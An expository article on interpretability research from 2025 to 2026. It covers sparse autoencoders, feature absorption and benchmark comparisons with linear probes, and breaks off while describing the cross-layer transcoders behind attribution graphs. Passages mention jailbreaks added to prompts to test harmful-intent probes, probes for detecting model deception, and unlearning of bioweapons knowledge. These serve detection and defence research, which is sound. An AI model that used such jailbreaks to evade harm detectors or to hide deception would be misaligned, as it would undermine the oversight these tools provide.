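# Circuit tracing and the partial retreat from sparse autoencoders, 2025 to 2026

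## What features, sparse autoencoders and circuits are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers design a large language model's training process, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the model, and these come with no labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering in three steps: divide the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Circuit tracing is an attempt at all three. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic presented it in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025, as a way to chart the steps a model takes from a particular prompt to its next word. The parts in their charts come from relatives of the sparse autoencoder, a tool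 that much of the field had worked on since 2023. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, also in March 2025.

### Inside a transformer

Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. For each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as an embedding, a fixed vector for the token at that position, and each layer then adds to it twice.

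Attention makes the first addition. An attention head scores earlier positions by their relevance to the current one and carries information over from those that score high. Separate sets of weights determine where the information comes from and what the head carries. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, makes the second addition and works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons.

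Since attention and MLP layers only add to the residual stream, its content at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. A blog tutorial that shares the title *Circuit Tracing* with the Anthropic paper bases its whole method on this fact, because a sum can be separated into the contributions of its terms. Normalisation complicates this by rescaling the stream before each attention and MLP layer, and the tutorial approximates it as multiplication by a constant. An "activation" is any list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and position.

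### Why single neurons mix meanings

Individual neurons are mostly poor units for studying language models, even though they seem the natural choice. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer learns very little from knowing that this neuron is active. Researchers call neurons that respond to such unrelated inputs polysemantic.

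The leading explanation assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, with the distance along that direction giving the concept's strength. Such a direction is called a feature, and it need not line up with any neuron. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Superposition is the hypothesis that models use this room to store many more features than they have neurons, with some overlap between the features.

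In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a model to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them with a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap reduces accuracy only when overlapping features are active together, which seldom happens with rare features. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

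Neurons can also mix meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues first tried to prevent superposition by training models in which very few neurons, sometimes only one, could be active at once, but the neurons still mixed meanings. They explain this with a toy model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the mixed neuron. This persuaded them to leave the language model's design unchanged and look for its features after training.

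### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of feature activations f, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the set of columns is the dictionary. Training lowers a loss with two terms, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write in essence as

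loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total feature activation, weighted by the coefficient λ. Researchers also fix every column of D to length one, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging D. Training uses no labels, so a person or another model has to look at the texts on which a feature fires and guess what it represents.

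Researchers commonly describe a trained sparse autoencoder with two numbers, L0 and fidelity. L0 is the average number of features active on an input, so a low L0 means a sparse dictionary. Fidelity is usually measured by replacing x with x̂ in the language model and seeing how much worse its predictions become.

A two-dimensional example shows what an SAE can and cannot do. It uses three unit vectors, d₁, d₂ and d₃, at 120 degrees to each other, a geometry that Elhage and colleagues observed in their toy models. The dot product of any two is −½. The three vectors are both the rows of E and the columns of D, and the offsets are zero. The encoder then takes the dot product of the input with each vector and sets negative results to zero.

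For the input 3·d₂, the dot products are −1.5, 3 and −1.5. The ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, which gives the code (0, 3, 0), and the decoder rebuilds 3·d₂ exactly from that code. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works for a feature of any strength, so three features fit into two dimensions without error as long as only one is active at a time.

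If the input is d₁ + d₂, its dot product with d₁ is 1 − ½ = ½, its dot product with d₂ is the same, and its dot product with d₃ is −1. The code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the decoder returns a vector in the right direction but half the correct length. Each active feature lowers the other's measured value, an effect called interference. The code (1, 1, 0) would reconstruct the input exactly, and an iterative search for the sparsest exact code would find it, but a single pass through this encoder does not. If all three features are equally active, the vectors sum to zero, and no method can distinguish the input from one with no active features.

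How much this matters depends on how often features are active at the same time. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 1% of the inputs with any of them active have two or more active. If each is active on half of inputs, the share is 57%.

Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods of dictionary learning before choosing the SAE, whose encoder can miss an available solution. They chose it partly because it scales to billions of examples, and partly because they worried that stronger methods might recover features that the model itself cannot reach. An SAE has much the same structure as an MLP layer, so the two should be about equally able to separate features. The argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that its proponents did not test it.

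The sparsity penalty also pushes feature activations below their true values, an effect called shrinkage. For the input 3·d₂, a code (0, f, 0) has the loss (3 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 3 − λ/2 rather than at 3. Rajamanoharan and colleagues addressed this by separating the decision whether a feature is active from the estimate of its strength, and their SAEs needed about half as many active features for comparable fidelity. Other 2024 designs dropped the penalty on total activation. The TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest values, and the JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature.

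### Transcoders, probes, steering and circuits

An SAE describes what is present in an activation at one point. It does not describe how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder has almost the same architecture, but researchers train it to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so that it can stand in for the layer. The gain is in how simply its features connect. Suppose feature i in an early layer and feature j in a later one are both active. The direct contribution of i to j through the residual stream is then

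(activation of i) × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

Only the first factor depends on the prompt. The second is fixed and can be read from the transcoders' weights. It describes the model only to the extent that the transcoders imitate it well, and the evidence that they do was mixed. Shi and colleagues contrasted a 2024 study, in which transcoders matched or beat SAEs on several small models, with a Google DeepMind release, in which they were strictly worse on a larger one. Ameisen and colleagues later built their graphs using cross-layer transcoders, whose features each write to many layers.

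Linear probes are much older and simpler. To test whether an activation contains information about some property, such as whether a word begins with S, a researcher collects labelled examples and fits a linear classifier to them, typically by logistic regression. The probe gives one direction for one property chosen in advance. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but the model may not use it. A probe can also fail when the information is present. Shi and colleagues describe two rare features that share one dimension with opposite signs. No linear readout accounts for more than half the variance of either, but a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

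Researchers test whether a direction has an effect by intervening on it. Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or scaling its strength up or down, and watching how the output changes. In the tutorial, a small transformer trained on children's stories had a transcoder feature that fired on the "a" of "Once upon a". Switching this feature on by hand in the prompt "This is a" made the model predict "time" with 99% confidence.

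A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce some behaviour. Circuits built from features looked likely to be far more compact than circuits built from neurons. Shi and colleagues describe work by Marks and colleagues on subject-verb agreement in a model of 70 million parameters, where circuits of about 100 SAE features explained most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. But feature circuits can leave a lot out. In the same study, the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller and reached a faithfulness score of only 0.21, and deleting the SAEs' reconstruction errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

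### Splitting and absorption

By the end of 2024, researchers knew that the features in an SAE's dictionary depend on the dictionary's size. A larger SAE may have separate features for algebra and geometry where a smaller one has a single feature for mathematics. This is called feature splitting, and it is not obviously a fault. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one SAE with separate features for words beginning with lowercase and uppercase "L", and said that either the separate features or a single combined one could be more useful.

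Feature absorption, which the same researchers identified and named, is a more serious problem. They studied an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". A feature specific to "short" fired instead, and its direction contained a component of "starts with S". When they removed that component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The narrower feature had absorbed the first-letter information, and nobody looking at typical examples of the broader feature would have noticed the gap.

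The sparsity penalty directly causes this absorption. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE that keeps the two features separate must activate both on it. If the SAE adds the general feature's direction to the specific feature, it can reconstruct the input equally well with only the specific feature active. For two perpendicular directions, each at strength 1, this reduces the penalty from 2λ to about 1.4λ. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four artificial features whose true directions they knew. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. When one feature was made to fire only in the presence of another, absorption appeared between those two but did not affect the other two.

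Tests of hundreds of SAEs on real language models found absorption in every one, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. This suggests that scaling up SAEs may not fix the problem. Absorption also matters for safety because a feature that appears to track deception might fail to fire in cases no one checked.

### What researchers hoped for

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) grew quickly. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues decomposed a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. During 2024, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, though only roughly 12 million of those ever fired. Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models that year, under the name Gemma Scope.

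Sharkey and colleagues recall that researchers initially hoped dictionary learning could identify the fundamental units of computation in neural networks. This hope, which went beyond finding some interpretable directions, motivated the growth. With those units, researchers could list what a model represents, watch for dangerous features while it runs, change its behaviour predictably, and follow its reasoning from feature to feature. On this view, the known defects were engineering problems. Larger dictionaries would reduce reconstruction errors, and better training objectives would deal with shrinkage and absorption.

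Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although they took the appearance of similar features in different models as a sign of the former. The Gemma Scope team warned that a dictionary of 30 million entries would not prove that 30 million features exist. Reconstruction errors were also still large. When OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, its language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

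## Late 2024 to March 2025: sparse autoencoders are tested against simpler methods

Researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of them. Until late 2024, most scored SAEs on sparsity and reconstruction error instead, but a good score on either does not show that a dictionary helps people understand or control a model. Between October 2024 and March 2025, four groups compared SAEs with baselines, the simpler methods an engineer would otherwise use, on downstream tasks. These are tasks that people can state and score without mentioning interpretability.

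### Removing knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small chat models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, "unlearn" what they knew about biological weapons. They tested the models on the 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Because a model can guess the right answer from four options, they kept only the questions that it answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, which left 172 for Gemma 2B.

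The researchers counted how often each feature fired on bioweapons text and on ordinary Wikipedia text. They discarded features that fired too often on the Wikipedia text and, from the rest, chose the ones that fired most often on the bioweapons text. Whenever a chosen feature fired, they replaced its value with a fixed negative number.

One feature of Gemma 2B fired on passages about natural selection and adaptation, with a maximum activation of about 11. It also fired on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, mostly on the correct option, A. With the feature set to zero, the model still chose A with a probability above 0.99. With the feature at about −20, the model chose C with a similarly high probability. Its scores on unrelated subjects dropped only when the value went below −30.

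SAE features never take negative values on their own, so forcing them to be negative puts the model into a state that normal text does not produce. The model might fail because of this disturbance, regardless of what the feature represents. Farrell and colleagues tested this by still intervening when the original feature was active, but pushing along the direction of a random feature instead. The unlearning became much weaker in Gemma 2 2B but worked as well as before in Gemma 2B, which suggests that the particular direction mattered little in Gemma 2B.

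The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which finetunes the weights of three layers to scramble activations on dangerous text while preserving them on ordinary text. Farrell and colleagues compared it with edits to 10, 20 or 50 features in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Both methods removed similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE edits did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but raised the loss on general web text less. After RMU, Gemma 2B oddly answered "A" to 62% of questions. The SAE edits left the weights untouched, so anyone who could run the model without the edits would recover the knowledge. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the ways of intervening with them would have to improve a great deal.

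Other researchers kept working on unlearning with SAEs. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) takes the opposite view in its title, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) is a later paper on the same approach. SAEBench, a suite of standard tests for SAEs, includes an evaluation based on the unlearning set-up.

### Detecting and steering concepts

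*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. The tests used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were machine-written descriptions of features in the SAEs under test, taken from the website Neuronpedia. This ought to have favoured the SAEs.

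Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and the Gemma model supplied ordinary responses for the other half. The detection test also included hard negatives, in which a related word appeared in a different sense. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

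In the steering test, the Gemma model answered everyday instructions while each method pushed it towards a given concept. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which gives low ratings more weight than an ordinary average does. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the combined score zero. They tried 14 strengths for each steering method and chose the best one using a separate set of instructions from those used for the final score.

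| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

These are averages over the four layers. LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights. Difference in means takes the average activation on examples with the concept, subtracts the average on examples without it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction for both detection and steering.

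The two SAE rows differ in how the feature was chosen. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples instead of the published descriptions to pick a feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionary usually contained a feature that tracked the concept, but the published description pointed to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues accept that automatic descriptions tend to name particular tokens and miss abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the poor SAE scores. The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914.

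A direction that detects a concept well is often poor at steering a model to produce it. Choosing SAE features that detected concepts well made steering slightly worse, and linear probes, which were among the best detectors, steered worse than SAEs.

### Choosing which features to steer

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) starts from that gap and distinguishes input features, which fire on particular tokens, from output features, which make the model produce particular tokens. One feature in an early layer of a Gemma 2 model fired reliably on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no useful effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat the word "school", as if continuing from "primary". Turning up a later-layer feature for hair produced fluent sentences about a girl's messy hair.

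They find output features with a simple calculation. First they multiply the feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the feature should most promote. They then amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and take the highest-ranked of those tokens. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary holds V tokens, they compute

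(1 − r/V) × p

The output score is how much the amplification raises this quantity. Computing it requires one run of the model per feature and no labelled examples. The hair feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature about 0.000005. Features with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the model, and few features had both a high output score and a strong tie to particular input tokens.

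Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, using only SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1. SAE steering scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original study. This was close to LoRA (0.602 and 0.580) but well below prompting (about 1.07 at both layers).

Arad and colleagues already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without any filter, so a good part of the improvement came from other differences in how they ran the test. Within their set-up, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also removes concepts from the average, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that the filter has removed its feature.

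A later study, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), by Wang, Hu and colleagues, compared 90 SAEs on three open models. It found some tendency for more interpretable features to steer better, most clearly in JumpReLU SAEs with few active features. AxBench had used less sparse SAEs because those were the ones with published descriptions, so low sparsity looked like a possible reason for their low scores.

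*Steering LLMs?* (2026) tested this among other things in another AxBench rerun on Gemma 2 9B. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had given their own posts, and matched each tag to the feature whose firing best predicted it. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. On several forums, SAE steering then equalled AxBench's LoRA score. It still fell short of prompting, and the SAE's sparsity made little difference.

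Some of this gain comes from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher on the new tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions. However, when Jørgensen and Hansen scored only whether the concept appeared in the answer, most of the gap between SAEs and prompting closed. Random features with their original descriptions scored about as low as in AxBench. Removing the output-score filter lowered performance only slightly, so good labels may account for much of the improvement that Arad and colleagues attributed to that filter.

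The replies show that AxBench understated the effect SAE features can have on a model's output, but they do not show that SAEs are a competitive way to control it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, which helps researchers test whether a feature's label is right but is less useful in a product.

### Probing with scarce, skewed or faulty data

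Linear probes usually work well with plenty of clean data, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for an advantage from SAEs when the training set is small or faulty. An ordinary probe trained on such data can learn patterns that don't hold elsewhere. If an SAE has already separated the activations into meaningful concepts, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts should make fewer such mistakes.

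They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran the main experiments on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to those features. The baselines were five standard classifiers that used the raw activations.

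With so many methods and SAEs to compare, a researcher could easily pick whichever SAE happened to do best on the test data. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues measured what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes as an option. They chose the best baseline on validation data and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates, chose again on validation data, and recorded the new test score. If SAE probes offered a real advantage, the second score would be higher.

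With enough balanced data, the researchers selected an SAE probe by validation for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. This was expected, because SAEs lose some information. For harder settings, the researchers varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any value tested. To test label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels. Corrupted validation data cannot be used to choose a method fairly, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better on average.

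The last setting was covariate shift, in which test examples come from a different distribution than the training examples. On eight such tasks, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. In one task, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all. The feature's automatically generated description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

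Some of Kantamneni and colleagues' own results had at first looked better for SAEs. In October 2024, a team at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. That team used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni's group had used only the value at the last token. When the group switched to the highest value, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

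The comparison was uneven, though, because the SAE probes now used the whole prompt while the baselines still used one token. The Anthropic team had extended its baseline to the whole prompt by taking the maximum of each raw activation dimension across tokens. That works poorly, since a single raw dimension seldom means anything. Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learns two directions, q and v. If x is the activation at a token, the dot product x·q determines the token's weight, and x·v is its contribution to the score. Adding this probe to the baselines reduced the SAEs' share of wins to 8.7%.

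Much the same happened when the researchers used SAEs to find faults in datasets. One feature fired on ungrammatical text and disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences marked as acceptable or not. A majority vote of three language models marked about 25% of the labels in a sample as wrong. In another dataset, a feature seemed to separate human writing from ChatGPT's because it fired on punctuation, and ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop. The researchers later found both faults with ordinary logistic regression, by looking at the sentences where the classifier disagreed with the labels and at the tokens it scored highest.

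The SAE kept a small advantage here. On the mislabelled CoLA sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, perhaps because the feature had not been fitted to the faulty labels. In a post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels said using the SAE was also much easier in practice, since Neuronpedia already had the descriptions. They also thought their baseline would miss a fault that was only the second or third strongest signal in the data.

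Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs dating from October 2023 to December 2024. Newer designs tended to perform slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and Engels also noted that newer designs brought no consistent improvement on most of SAEBench's downstream tasks, even though they reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity.

### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent study

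Most of these studies used SAEs from Gemma Scope. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team that made Gemma Scope, published their own negative results. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever to help with ambitious goals such as catching a deceptive model, they should already allow something that other methods could not easily do. They tested SAEs on detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose.

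The team labeled prompts by the user's intent, regardless of the model's response, so a harmful prompt counted as harmful even if a jailbreak (text added to get past the model's refusals) succeeded. Harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some prompts and made others harmless while keeping the alarming words, for example by asking how many words the text contained.

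The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and validated them on 1,014. Another 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and included jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that were not in the training data. The probes took their input from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the model. The team expected sparse SAE probes to do best on the out-of-distribution examples, because a rule built from a few real concepts should still work when a request is disguised in a new way.

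The dense linear probe, which reads the whole activation, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. The perfect training score is weak evidence, because activations at this layer have 3,584 dimensions, and a linear classifier can usually separate 4,046 points in that many dimensions whatever their labels. The out-of-distribution score shows that a probe can detect harmful intent from a single direction in the model's activations, and that this direction still works on new jailbreaks.

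Probes on a single SAE feature tested whether the dictionary had isolated harmful intent as one unit. These probes performed much worse and failed to fit even the training data, which suggests the dictionary had not isolated it, at least not cleanly.

The team tested whether probes on a small number of features would be enough. With about 20 features, the probes fitted the training data and were nearly perfect on held-out examples of the same kind. The team had predicted that they would also generalise better than the dense probe, but they did worse on the out-of-distribution set. In its summary the team describes their performance as distinctly worse, but in its detailed results it reports only a small remaining gap from about five features upwards.

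One possible explanation for the SAEs' weaker performance was their training data. The original Gemma Scope SAEs, even those for the chat model, were trained on ordinary web text and might have missed features that matter only in conversation. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and also finetuned the old ones on it. Both approaches closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Resetting some features before finetuning, or adding the probes' training prompts to the data, made no significant difference.

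Finally, the team fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. This probe can use everything the SAE preserves, with no limit on the number of features, so any loss must come from the reconstruction. The loss in AUROC was about 0.002 on held-out data of the same kind. Out of distribution, it was 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with a finetuned one, so the SAE had discarded or distorted information that mattered mainly on new kinds of prompts.

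The team did find one good use for its SAEs, which was spotting flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could do well by detecting punctuation. The features also exposed differences in formatting, such as closing brackets. Smith and colleagues doubted they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, without reading through the data. They accepted, however, that Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws by simpler means.

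### How much the result counts against SAEs

Linear probes learn from labels and SAEs do not, which alone should give the probes an advantage on the training distribution. The team reduced this difference by letting the SAE probes use the same labels to choose and weight their features. The results also do not fit this explanation well. If the dense probe did better only because it had labels, it should have lost its advantage when the data changed, but its advantage was clearest there.

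The comparison may understate how useful SAEs are, because the team used SAE features to find the spurious patterns and removed those patterns before training both kinds of probe on the cleaned data. Without this clean-up, the dense probe would presumably have learned the patterns too and generalised less well.

The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent. The datasets' creators decided what counts as harmful, and the model may represent danger, violence, profanity and many other things separately. A dense probe can combine hundreds of these into one useful direction. A perfect SAE would give each its own feature, so a probe on one feature would fail even though the SAE had separated the concepts correctly. The reconstruction result is harder to explain this way, because a probe on the reconstructions can use every feature at once, and it still lost accuracy out of distribution.

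Smith and colleagues considered this explanation and three others. The SAE might have learned the relevant concepts badly, missed some of them, or represented the spurious patterns as neatly as the real ones, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to pick the real ones. They guessed that several of these explanations were true. Better training might fix badly learned or missing concepts. If good SAEs do not isolate concepts like harmful intent, the problem is more basic, because safety work needs those concepts.

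Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic who had led earlier work on feature circuits, objected to the inference itself. In the discussion of the post, he argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not give sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had similarly conceded about their own study that even a model's true features might help a probe only mildly.

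A member of the team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that the gap was large enough to suggest that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts or that harmful intent was not one of them. Marks's point weakens the argument that an SAE's dictionary must be bad if a probe trained on its features loses to a simpler one. It matters less for choosing which tool to use, where the four groups' results mostly agree.

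### What the team decided

The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs lower priority for the time being. It planned instead to compare models before and after further training, study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. It set out a broader strategy only in December 2025.

Smith and colleagues described their probing results as disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the change. They also considered failures in other groups' studies of unlearning, steering and probing, and a recent result from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. SAEs also had known defects, such as absorption, missing features, and features that fail to fire when they should. The successes against proper baselines seemed few and rather contrived. One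 example was stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily. The team argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, convincing uses should not be so hard to find.

They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but did not call them useless or advise everyone to stop working on them. They kept SAEs among their own tools and expected them to help most with exploring unexplained behaviour. They recommended that researchers who continued working on SAEs prioritise studying why they fail on downstream tasks over improving reconstruction at a given sparsity. They saw some promise in Matryoshka SAEs, a recent design that appeared to reduce absorption, and said they might return to SAE research if the field started making progress on the core problems.

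They were also pessimistic about methods built on SAEs. They thought transcoders were unlikely to transform the field soon and might never do so. That same month, Ameisen and colleagues presented attribution graphs made from transcoders.

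## March 2025: how an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced its next token on one prompt. Its nodes include the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each position and the tokens the model might output. Each edge shows how much one node contributed directly to another. To draw a graph, Ameisen and colleagues train transcoders for the model, use them to rewrite the model's computation on the prompt, and work backwards from the output to find what contributed to it.

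### Earlier feature circuits

By March 2025, researchers had been building circuits out of learned features for about a year. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built causal graphs from interpretable features and automated the process enough to find thousands of circuits without choosing the behaviours by hand. They also made a classifier generalise better by deleting the features that a person judged irrelevant to its task.

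SAE features are awkward for this purpose when an MLP layer lies between them. The earlier feature affects the later one through very many neurons, each with a nonlinearity, so the size of the effect varies with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. An experiment on a single input cannot show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

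With transcoders, the connection between two features includes a fixed factor that a researcher can calculate from the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on one of these models, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. To find a circuit, they started from one feature, kept only its strongest inputs, and did the same for each of those inputs.

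Ameisen and colleagues describe the core logic of their method as essentially the same. They added features that write to many layers, nodes for the transcoders' errors, pruning that takes the whole graph into account, and an interactive viewer.

### The cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder replaces one MLP layer. If several layers work together on one step, separate transcoders show that step as a series of near-identical features. Layers often work together this way because the residual stream in many models grows larger from layer to layer, so information written early becomes relatively weaker after normalisation unless later layers write it again. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features.

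The cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, replaces such a row with features that write to many layers at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) is the output of the model's own MLP there, the CLT computes

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

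E(ℓ) is the encoder matrix for layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations there. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. D(k→ℓ) is the decoder matrix that carries features from layer k to the MLP output of layer ℓ. A feature in the third layer therefore has one decoder vector for the third layer's MLP, another for the fourth layer's, and so on to the last. The estimate ŷ(ℓ) is the sum of what all features in layer ℓ and earlier layers write to layer ℓ.

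Training lowers the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over layers

sparsity loss = λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ), summed over all features in all layers

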